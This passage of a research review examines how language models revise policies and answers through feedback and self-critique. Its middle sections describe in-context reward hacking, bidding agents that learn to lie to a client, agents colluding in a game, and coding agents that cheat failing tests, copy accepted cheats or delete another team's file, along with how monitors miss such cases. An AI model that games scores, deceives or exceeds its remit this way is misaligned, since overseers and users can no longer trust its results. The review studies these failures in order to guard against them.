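The ablations suggest that the model was using the rewards. Replacing every reward with 0 lowered performance, as did keeping only the last three attempts in the prompt. Asking the model for a different answer each time, without rewards, worked much worse than the full method.

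*PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses written feedback to improve programs for a wrestling game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring. After a set of matches, one call to a language model uses the program and the match data to list the program's weaknesses, coding errors and possible fixes. Another call uses this list to write a new program.

Programs written this way won more often than programs that a model revised directly from the match data. The paper calls this a comparison with and without reflection, but both versions received feedback. The result therefore supports summarising the data before revising the program, but doesn't show what would happen without feedback. In a separate test, a memory of reflections from earlier rounds also raised win rates. The memory merges repeated lessons because Lv and colleagues found that a long memory led to worse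 code.

The published example is weaker evidence that the reflections were accurate. The first program had a win rate of 0.47 against an opponent that moved at random. According to the reflection, the program handled multiple enemies badly, although the game has only one opponent. The reflection also recommended replacing the fixed energy threshold at which the ball stops moving. The next program's win rate was 0.55, but its description is almost the same as the first program's and still includes stopping below a threshold. The higher win rate may have come from a change the description leaves out, or from chance.

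### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how informative the rewards were. In the Game of 24, the model could compare the scores of different steps and attempts. In MiniGrid, the reward was 0 at every step until the model reached the goal, much like the ablation in which Song and colleagues replaced every reward with 0. Both results fit the idea that a record of rewards is useful only if the rewards differ between good and bad choices.

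The timing of the feedback also matters. The MiniGrid models received new feedback before every move, so a misunderstanding could affect the agent immediately and repeatedly. In PolicyEvolve, a mistaken reflection leads to a new program, which joins the main pool only after reaching a win rate of 60% against the programs already there, so a bad revision needn't replace a good one.

The studies also measured success differently. The 90% in the Game of 24 is the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, which can't fall as the number of attempts grows. Yang and colleagues counted every episode, so each bad decision could lower the result. This can't fully explain why the results differed, because the success rate of individual attempts in the Game of 24 also rose, though it dipped in the rounds where the model was asked for something new.

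Model strength is another likely factor. GPT-4.1 is far more capable than the models used in MiniGrid, and the tests on gene screens suggest that recent models use experimental results better than older ones. But size alone doesn't predict how well a model uses feedback, since the policy summary harmed the 8-billion-parameter Llama much more than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen.

Instructions to explore also had different effects on different tasks. A model can easily write a new sequence of calculations in the Game of 24, but in one of the protein datasets it had to decide which of 159,129 variants would be most informative. Akke and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty about the search space. None of the three measures of exploration changed significantly, probably because the models already intended to explore but couldn't tell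 which candidates would teach them most.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Keeping the best policy so far prevents a bad revision from replacing it, provided that its high score wasn't just luck, but doesn't make the next revision better. Zeng and Luo (2026), in *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, tested a system with this kind of protection. A language model chose which mutations to measure next and adjusted a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins. In each of six rounds, the program received 96 new measurements. The system kept a change to the program only if it improved predictions on the data already collected.

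In the control version, the model made one set of recommendations, in the first round, and the system then only retrained the program on new data. Over 36 datasets, repeated feedback identified 39.1% of the best mutations, and a single set of recommendations identified 39.0%. The model's changes did improve the program when a fixed rule chose the measurements, but Zeng and Luo didn't compare repeated feedback with a single set of recommendations in that setting. The protection also didn't cover the model's choice of measurements, since existing data can't show how useful an untested batch will be.

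None of these studies isolates the effect of restarting, although HuGo starts again when its edits stop helping. A restart is less useful if the new attempt begins the same way. If each run of Codex independently had an 89.5% chance of starting with its usual training method, three new runs would all start with it 72% of the time. The experiments by Lim and colleagues support naming a different strategy more than they support simply asking for another attempt.

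Sampling several candidates has the same limitation. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the Game of 24 problems in a single attempt. If it had an independent 6% chance on every problem, 50 attempts would solve

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

of them. Fifty attempts actually solved 49%, so the model must have had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others. More samples from the same prompt do little for the second group. Showing the model its earlier attempts and their rewards helped it solve many of these problems too.

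Trimming the history has mixed results. In MiniGrid, the prompts without feedback worked best. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, keeping only three attempts lowered performance, and a longer history seemed to help a little on competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B solved 40% of the problems when they limited its history to 8,000 tokens and 47% when they allowed 32,000.

The information left after trimming the history probably matters more than the history's length. Deleting old attempts also deletes their scores, so the model may repeat a mistake. The biochemical agents lost the table of earlier experiments but still had a statistical tool fitted to the results, and their scores didn't clearly fall. PolicyEvolve keeps the lessons from earlier matches and merges duplicates.

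## When the score rewards the wrong rule

Refinement removes a rule when the policy scores higher without it. If a harmful rule raises the score, refinement keeps or strengthens the rule.

Suppose a bug in the forager's game awards a point every time the forager puts a berry down in the hut, even if it has just picked that berry up from the floor. A forager that fetches the three red berries puts them down on turn 10 and scores 3. In the 15 turns left, it can pick up a berry and put it down again seven times, for a return of 10 with only three berries in the hut. A forager that harvests both bushes brings six berries to the hut and scores 6, so a loop that compares returns will keep the worse policy.

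More careful testing doesn't help. Extra rollouts would only confirm that the pick-up rule raises the return, and testing predictions, as EvoBelief does, would show that putting a berry down earns a point every time.

This is in-context reward hacking, in which the score rises from round to round but real quality doesn't. An ordinary mistake, such as the forager's faulty energy rule, lowers the score along with real quality, so feedback counts against it. A hack also differs from a lucky result because its higher score persists in new rollouts. The model doesn't have to intend to exploit the score. It might add the pick-up rule to keep the hut tidy, and the loop would still reward the rule.

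### The essay-editing experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, demonstrated this early, using essays instead of policies. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for university applications. One copy of a language model acted as judge, scoring each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggesting improvements. Another copy acted as author and rewrote the essay. Both copies had the same scoring guide, and they repeated the cycle five times.

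The researchers then hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score the essays using that guide. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody scored more than one essay from the same series of rewrites.

When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, its scores for the original versions were similar to those of human readers. As the essays were rewritten, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar was the only quality that kept improving according to both the judge and the human readers. Human scores for depth, detail and style either stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in the last few. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays were rising.

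Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role could see one or three earlier rounds. When the judge and the author saw the same number of rounds, and so had the same context, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores. The gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays per condition, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap.

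The researchers think that two copies of one model misread the scoring guide in the same way, and that their shared history leads both towards essays that exploit the misreading. Identical weights can't be the whole cause, because a third copy of the model scored each essay without seeing the history, and its scores stayed close to the human readers' scores.

Some researchers use the term more broadly. Pan and colleagues discuss a study by Alexander Pan and others in which models revised tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic in the process. This resembles the request to leave berries for the birds, because the score left out something people cared about.

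### Agents that follow their own reward history

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a record of past rewards can draw an agent away from behaviour it learned in training. The agent makes a choice, receives a reward, and sees all its earlier choices and rewards in the next prompt, but it doesn't rewrite any rules.

In one test, the agent solves mathematics problems with or without a coding tool. Using the tool subtracts 0.7 from the score, and reasoning without it subtracts 0.2. A correct answer adds 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If the agent can solve an easy problem either way, it scores 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 with the tool and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 without. On a hard problem, the tool's extra deduction of 0.5 means that using it increases the expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5 / 5 = 10 percentage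 points.

Han and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-4B, and two versions of Qwen that they had trained to favour the tool. One version learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), the other from rewards (GRPO). The table gives results on hard problems as percentages, first with an empty history and then after five easy problems.

| Model | Tool use: empty history | After five easy problems | Accuracy: empty history | After five easy problems |
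| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |

All four used the tool less, and the two trained versions lost the most accuracy. Han and colleagues emphasise that both ended up less accurate than the untrained model, but for DPO the difference is only 1.3 points.

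This part of the study is weak evidence of reward hacking. Under the paper's reward values, the GRPO version's average reward on a hard problem fell from about 2.47 to 1.97, so giving up the tool lowered the score too. The agents had seen only easy problems, where skipping the tool was the right choice, and they kept skipping it on hard ones. Feedback on a few hard problems might have corrected this mistake.

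The other test is closer to reward hacking. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a three-round game in which each decides whether to collude. Colluders each gain 20% of their capital if enough agents collude and lose 20% if too few do, while agents that stay out keep what they have. Every agent sees the others' choices and results.

When collusion needed four agents, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first. Training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Collusion then rose from round to round when it needed two or four agents, but when it needed six or eight, early attempts failed, which discouraged later ones.

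The rewards largely determined this result, since successful collusion was always profitable and breaking the rule carried no penalty. The agents also backed off when collusion lost money, so they seem to have been following the rewards. Refinement depends on the same responsiveness to rewards, which helped GPT-4.1 improve at the Game of 24 but does not distinguish rewards for good rules from rewards for bad ones.

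### Bidders that rewrite their strategies

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agents revise a written policy. Two agents compete for a contract, such as building an online shop. Each has a private profile with its true costs, skills and delivery time. GPT-4o plays the client, which sees only what the agents claim. Another copy of GPT-4o checks every statement against the private profiles.

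The refinement loop has three steps:

1. The agent bids in a session of five turns under its current policy, a set of instructions in words.
2. It learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback, and reflects on the reasons.
3. It rewrites its policy.

Ying and colleagues ran the loop on 50 contracts with six models. The table gives percentages for the condition in which the prompt neither allowed nor prohibited deception.

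| Model | Bids won: before | After | Turns with a false claim: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 48 | 64 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 36 | 54 | 70 |
| Grok 4 | 10 | 40 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8 | 44 | 52 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 32 | 44 | 56 |

Every model won more often and made false claims in more of its turns. When the prompt permitted deception, Gemini's reflections contained an explicit decision to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's did in 60%. Many of the false claims were therefore probably deliberate.

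However, the set-up strongly favoured lying. Ying and colleagues wrote the profiles so that neither bidder meets the client's needs. In their example, the client has $5,000 and 14 days. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. The client is prompted to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but has no way to check whether those promises are true. Bidders never have to deliver the work, so they face no penalty for lying.

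Every model's agents were also deceptive before any revision, with a false claim in at least 84% of sessions, so the experiment mostly shows deception increasing rather than emerging. It also covers only one rewrite, which is too few to support the paper's description of deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that other strategies couldn't displace over time.

The size of the gains is uncertain too. The "before" figures match the paper's results for bidding in a single turn. With one turn per session, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of deceptive sessions, but for Qwen the figures are 52% and 88%. The client's instructions also require it to choose one of the two bidders, yet in these sessions their win rates total between 4% and 12%.

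In a smaller test on ten contracts, Ying and colleagues told some agents not to lie when they rewrote their policies. This could have shown whether lying was necessary, but the agents still made false claims. Gemini won every bid, and only about 40% of its turns contained a false claim. However, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 when agents revised without this instruction. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their measure counts false claims, so these agents made more false claims in fewer turns.

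The evidence that deception transfers better to new situations has the same problem. On nine new contracts, Qwen won every bid with a policy revised under deception guidance and 67% of them with one revised under honesty guidance. But the honesty guidance hadn't made the agents honest, so this isn't a clean comparison between lying and telling the truth.

### How often current agents cheat

Newer and larger studies have measured how often agents cheat while doing a task. Those studies don't involve policies that a model revises over several rounds, so they can't show how often refinement produces a hack.

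The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates at the high end of the range, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

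Each scenario ran five times, so 0.8% is about one run in 125. With so few runs, no model has a narrow 95% interval. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The differences between the top models may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% can't be.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how cheating spreads. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna.

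When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams with an empty record did not receive it, 4 of 68 cheated.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a label that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

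In one of Vaid's comparisons, agents saw a record that presented an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 used it again. A model in a refinement loop similarly sees its earlier program alongside a good result, so a cheat that is accepted once may well survive later rounds.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

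### Safeguards

The most direct remedy is to fix the score, but someone must first notice the flaw. In Gallego's *Specification Self-Correction*, rewriting the scoring guide removed most of the planted flaws, though real flaws may be harder to notice. Limiting what a policy can access also helps, since one of Gallego's models could exploit its access to the game's internal state when he asked it to.

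Another safeguard is a measure that the loop never uses to choose or revise policies. If the loop did use it, the loop could start to exploit that measure's flaws too. Vaid similarly recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. Hu and Tang's unused test items can expose a lucky result but not a flawed score, because a forager that keeps picking up the same berries would score 10 in every new game. Counting the berries in the hut at the end of the game would reveal the problem. If the return rises over several rounds while this count stays at three, the rising return isn't a sign of progress.

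A separate judge can also help. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the judge should at least not share the author model's history, although they did not test a judge built on a different model. Extra information may matter more than independence. In the bidding experiment, the client and the auditor were both GPT-4o, but only the auditor could see the private profiles. The auditor agreed well with human experts about which turns were deceptive.

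Catching a hack doesn't always stop it from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats would help. The question matters for refinement because systems such as HuGo keep a history of rejected edits so that the model doesn't repeat them. If a rejected edit was a hack, the history also shows the model how to do it.

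Automatic monitors also miss some cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the cheating rates from its monitor as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm every case its tool detected, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases the tool missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) argues that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and plants known loopholes in tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. Developers could test a refinement loop the same way before relying on it, but passing would show only that the loop had avoided the loopholes they planted.

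Wrong rules are easier to spot in policies written in code or words than in neural networks, because a person can read them. A rule to pick up berries from the hut floor would look odd to anyone who knew the purpose of the game. Reading is much harder when the policy is long or changes completely in every round, as Qwen2.5's cart policy nearly did, and easier when each revision changes a few lines. The reader also has to know what the policy is supposed to achieve. A rule to pick every berry on both bushes looks sensible to someone who doesn't know that the owner wants one left on each for the birds.

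## Revising answers and strategies by self-critique alone

A model that revises its work by self-critique alone doesn't use a score, so a flawed one can't mislead it. This method takes little compute because the answer or strategy doesn't have to be run, and it may be the only option when a task has no simulator or answer key. But the model has to find its mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them.

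### Self-Refine and Reflexion

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) turned self-critique into a general method with three prompts. The model writes a draft from the first prompt. It then critiques the draft using the second, which includes examples of comments that identify a specific fault and suggest a fix. It writes a new version using the third, which includes the earlier drafts and comments. The model repeats the feedback and revision steps up to four times, or until it judges the work good enough.

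The table gives GPT-4's results on five of the seven tasks, as percentages.

| Task | Measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply in a conversation | Comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a text | Comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Write a text using 20–30 given concepts | Concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Make a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
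| Solve school mathematics problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Accuracy on math problems hardly improved, because the critic rarely noticed an error. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good on 94% of the problems, although only 74.8% of its first answers were right. If both figures cover the same problems, ChatGPT approved at least three quarters of its wrong answers. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

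Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases from the programming and mathematics tasks in which revision failed. In 33% of them the feedback misidentified where the error was, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% failed because the model applied good feedback incorrectly.

Reflexion appeared at about the same time and looks similar, but it depends on a signal of success or failure. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had an agent attempt a task, then asked a model to explain in a few sentences what had gone wrong. The agent tried again with its last one to three explanations in the prompt. The signal came from a different source in each kind of task:

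- In ALFWorld, the text-based household game, a fixed rule flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Another version used a language model as the judge.
- In HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the correct one.
- In programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, and the computer ran them.

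With the fixed rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. Accuracy on HotPotQA rose by about 20 points, but the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its score couldn't fall. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%.

Programming comes closest to self-critique, because the model writes the tests from its own understanding of the problem. On a second set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 77.1%. In that set, 16.3% of the programs that passed all their tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing the tests on 50 hard Rust problems. Accuracy was 60% with no revision, 68% with the full method and 52% with reflection alone. Without tests, the model couldn't tell when a program was finished, so it kept revising and broke some that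 worked. But the drop from 60% to 52% is only four programs.

A reflection can misdiagnose a failure and still help by recording a useful fact, as a published example from ALFWorld shows. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, took the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it attributed the failure to the order of its search and planned to find the lamp before the mug, but it also noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, took the mug first anyway, and switched on the lamp.

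### The objection

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that the gains in several earlier studies came from outside information. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. In the other, which they called intrinsic self-correction, only the model's own review determined whether the answer changed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

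| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds with the answer key | Two rounds without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The answer key helps even a model that learns nothing from reviewing its answers. Each common-sense question has five options. A model that knows its first choice is wrong and guesses among the other four, then, if that fails, among the remaining three, finds the right option with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-correction.

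Without the answer key, self-critique cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on these questions by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option.

They also found a weakness in the Self-Refine experiment on writing text with given concepts. The prompt for the first draft didn't clearly state that the text had to include every concept, whereas the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. In a replication with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the researchers added the missing instruction to the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of critique came from a better description of the task, much as the fixed list of advice accounted for some of the improvement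 in the MiniGrid reward functions.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on problems where a program can check every solution and every critique. In graph colouring, the model colours points so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to restack blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with misleading names. GPT-4 could revise its solution up to 15 times. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns come from a separate test of GPT-4's judgements.

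| Task | One attempt | With self-critique | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 judged 72.4% of solutions correctly, but a critic that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. Its critiques also cited connections that didn't exist. In the Game of 24, the model sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

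With self-critique, performance collapsed on graph colouring but rose 15 points on Blocksworld, so the paper's description of a collapse does not apply to both. An outside checker raised the Blocksworld score further, to as much as 87%.

### Why a critic approves a false rule

Suppose the model that wrote the forager's policy also criticises it. If its critique still assumes that red berries are poisonous, the ban on them will look like a sensible precaution, and the model may even recommend making it stricter. The model could find the faulty energy rule by rereading the policy, but it can't find out that way how long a bare bush takes to regrow.

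A second reading helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose the model wrongly infers from the description that there are poisonous berries in 30% of its readings. If the critic's errors were independent of the author's, both would make this mistake in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If the critic always repeated the author's mistake, it would miss the false rule in all 30%. Seeing the draft probably moves the critic towards the second case, since the draft states the claim as fact. In the essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues, judge scores also diverged more from human scores when the judge and author shared more history.

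Critics can also reject a rule that is right, as GPT-4 did with graph colourings. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, combines both errors in one equation:

Δ = (1 − A) × recovery − A × harm

Here A is the accuracy of the first answers, recovery is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and harm is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 2%, revision adds 10.8 percentage points when A is 60% but subtracts 0.4 when A is 95%. A strong model can therefore lose accuracy even if its recovery rate is much higher than its harm rate.

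### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Zhang measured these rates for 29 open-weight models, including some trained to reason at length before answering. One round of self-critique lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. On the reading questions, all five wordings of the revision prompt lowered average accuracy across 11 models, and the neutral wording lowered it the least.

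On mathematics, OLMo-3-7B was an extremely lenient critic. It answered 533 of 1,319 problems correctly but explicitly approved 869 of its answers, so at least 336 of the approved answers were wrong. The system kept another 432 by default because its rule for changing answers was cautious. Revision did not change whether any answer was correct.

In Zhang's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B made the largest gain on mathematics, from 17.4% to 43.0%, but *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.0% for the same model on the same test. The model's first answers in Zhang's experiment were therefore unusually poor, perhaps because of the prompt or a length limit, and the second pass may mainly have made up for that.

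Reasoning models had mixed results. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 130 mathematics answers and made 44 correct ones wrong, for a gain of 6.5 points. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3 points on the causal questions, but on mathematics, where it already scored about 92%, it corrected 27 answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. About half of its first mathematics answers had reached the limit on reasoning length, so the mathematics result doesn't show how well it reviews finished reasoning.

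*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) likewise found only marginal gains from adding self-correction to DeepSeek-V3. It suggests that such models already check their work while producing the first answer. If so, the first score already includes some self-correction, and a small gain from a second pass doesn't mean the model is bad at it.

The strongest evidence against the original objection comes from planning. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave the model a list of every action's preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible) to use when critiquing its plans. The model checked a plan one action at a time and worked out the new state after each. If it found a fault, the next attempt's prompt included both the plan and the critique.

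On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. On a hard delivery-planning task, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve on Blocksworld.

Both of the large Blocksworld gains exceed the 15 points GPT-4 gained there from self-critique, though the models and prompts also differ. Bohnet and colleagues explain that a planning problem includes its own rules, so the critic can follow a fixed procedure instead of giving a general opinion of the answer. Such a procedure would help with the forager's energy rule, which contradicts the description, but it would help with red berries only if the critic also checked whether the description mentions poison.

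Self-critique can therefore work well without outside feedback when the task supplies explicit conditions to check, so the claim that models cannot correct their reasoning this way is too strong. On other questions, self-critique still often makes correct answers wrong. These experiments don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at critique but may also make fewer errors to correct.

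### Strategies that no match had tested

Most of these studies concern single answers, but Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, and in each round two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

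With each prompting style, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language. In the refinement condition, based on Self-Refine, the model listed criticisms of its strategy and then rewrote it. The model had information about the game but no payoffs from matches. GPT-4o then translated all the strategies into Python, and the strategies played each other. The table gives the average points per round for the first strategy in each pair.

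| Pairing | GPT-4o: no critique | With critique | Claude: no critique | With critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.57 | 1.42 | 2.18 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 2.53 | 1.41 | 2.10 |
| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.86 |
| Neutral against neutral | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.50 |

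The aggressive strategies improved because they cooperated more, which also benefited their opponents. The models could do this without feedback because they already knew a lot about the game. Many of their cooperative and neutral strategies resembled Tit-for-Tat, a famous strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. But revision made the aggressive strategies less aggressive, so a higher payoff doesn't necessarily mean that a strategy follows the instruction better.

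Self-critique lowered the score of Claude's neutral strategies to 2.50 points. They had almost reached the 3 points that steady cooperation gives, so revision could raise their score only slightly but could lower it a lot. A few matches between them would have revealed the drop, but the critic had no match results. The paper concludes that critique left cooperative and neutral strategies largely unaffected, which is true of GPT-4o but not of Claude.

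Critique also didn't fix a weakness in Claude's cooperative strategies. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, they earned 2.07 points against each other without critique and 2.05 with it. GPT-4o's earned 2.62 without critique, so a better result was possible. The paper reports averages over groups of strategies, so it doesn't show which rules the critics changed.

Willis and colleagues then simulated populations of 12 players in which successful players gradually replaced the others until only one attitude remained. The results give mixed support to their worry that critique makes aggression more viable. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, aggression took over in 16% of Claude's 100 runs with critique, compared with 4% without it. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, critique raised the figure from 36% to 50% for Claude but lowered it from 66% to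 49% for GPT-4o.

### Training a model to reflect

Training can improve a model's reflections, but the methods for doing so reintroduce an outside signal. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, a program checks the model's first attempt. If the attempt fails, the model is told so, writes a reflection and tries again. If the second attempt succeeds, reinforcement learning makes the words of the reflection more likely in future. The answer earns no reward, because the aim is to teach the model to reflect in general rather than to solve one kind of task.

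Bensal and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, the model had to call the right software function with the right values. In the other, Countdown, it had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models, which made second attempts only at problems they had failed.

| Model and task | Untrained: first attempt | After second attempt | Trained: first attempt | After second attempt |
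| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 7B, function calls | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, function calls | 64.9 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

Averaged across all the trained models, accuracy after two attempts rose by 9.0 points on function calls and 16.0 on Countdown. Most of that gain appeared on the first attempt, before any reflection, when accuracy rose by 7.8 and 12.3 points. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice in reflecting improves reasoning more generally.

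Second attempts also succeeded more often after training, with the smallest Qwen2.5 model solving about 16% of the Countdown problems it had failed on the first try, up from about 4%. These figures don't separate the effect of reflection from the benefit of simply trying again. The method needs a model with some initial ability, and Llama 3.2 3B never learned to correct its function calls.

A reflection in this system helps with only one problem. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, trained a model to write lessons that carry over to new tasks. One copy of Qwen2.5-7B, the actor, plays several episodes under a set of written instructions. Another copy, the reflector, reads the instructions, the results and the full record of the episodes, then writes better instructions. The instructions are a policy in words, so the method resembles the refinement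 loop in earlier sections, except that training changes the reflector's weights.

During training, the actor replays the same episodes under the new instructions, and the actor's average reward becomes the reflector's reward. To discourage advice that fits only those episodes, the prompt specifies that the reflector should write for future tasks. In the tests, the actor faces new episodes every round, from task types that were not in the reflector's training. The table gives success rates in percent for reflectors that read five episodes at a time. The first two tasks are from ALFWorld and the others are from MiniHack, a set of small grid games.

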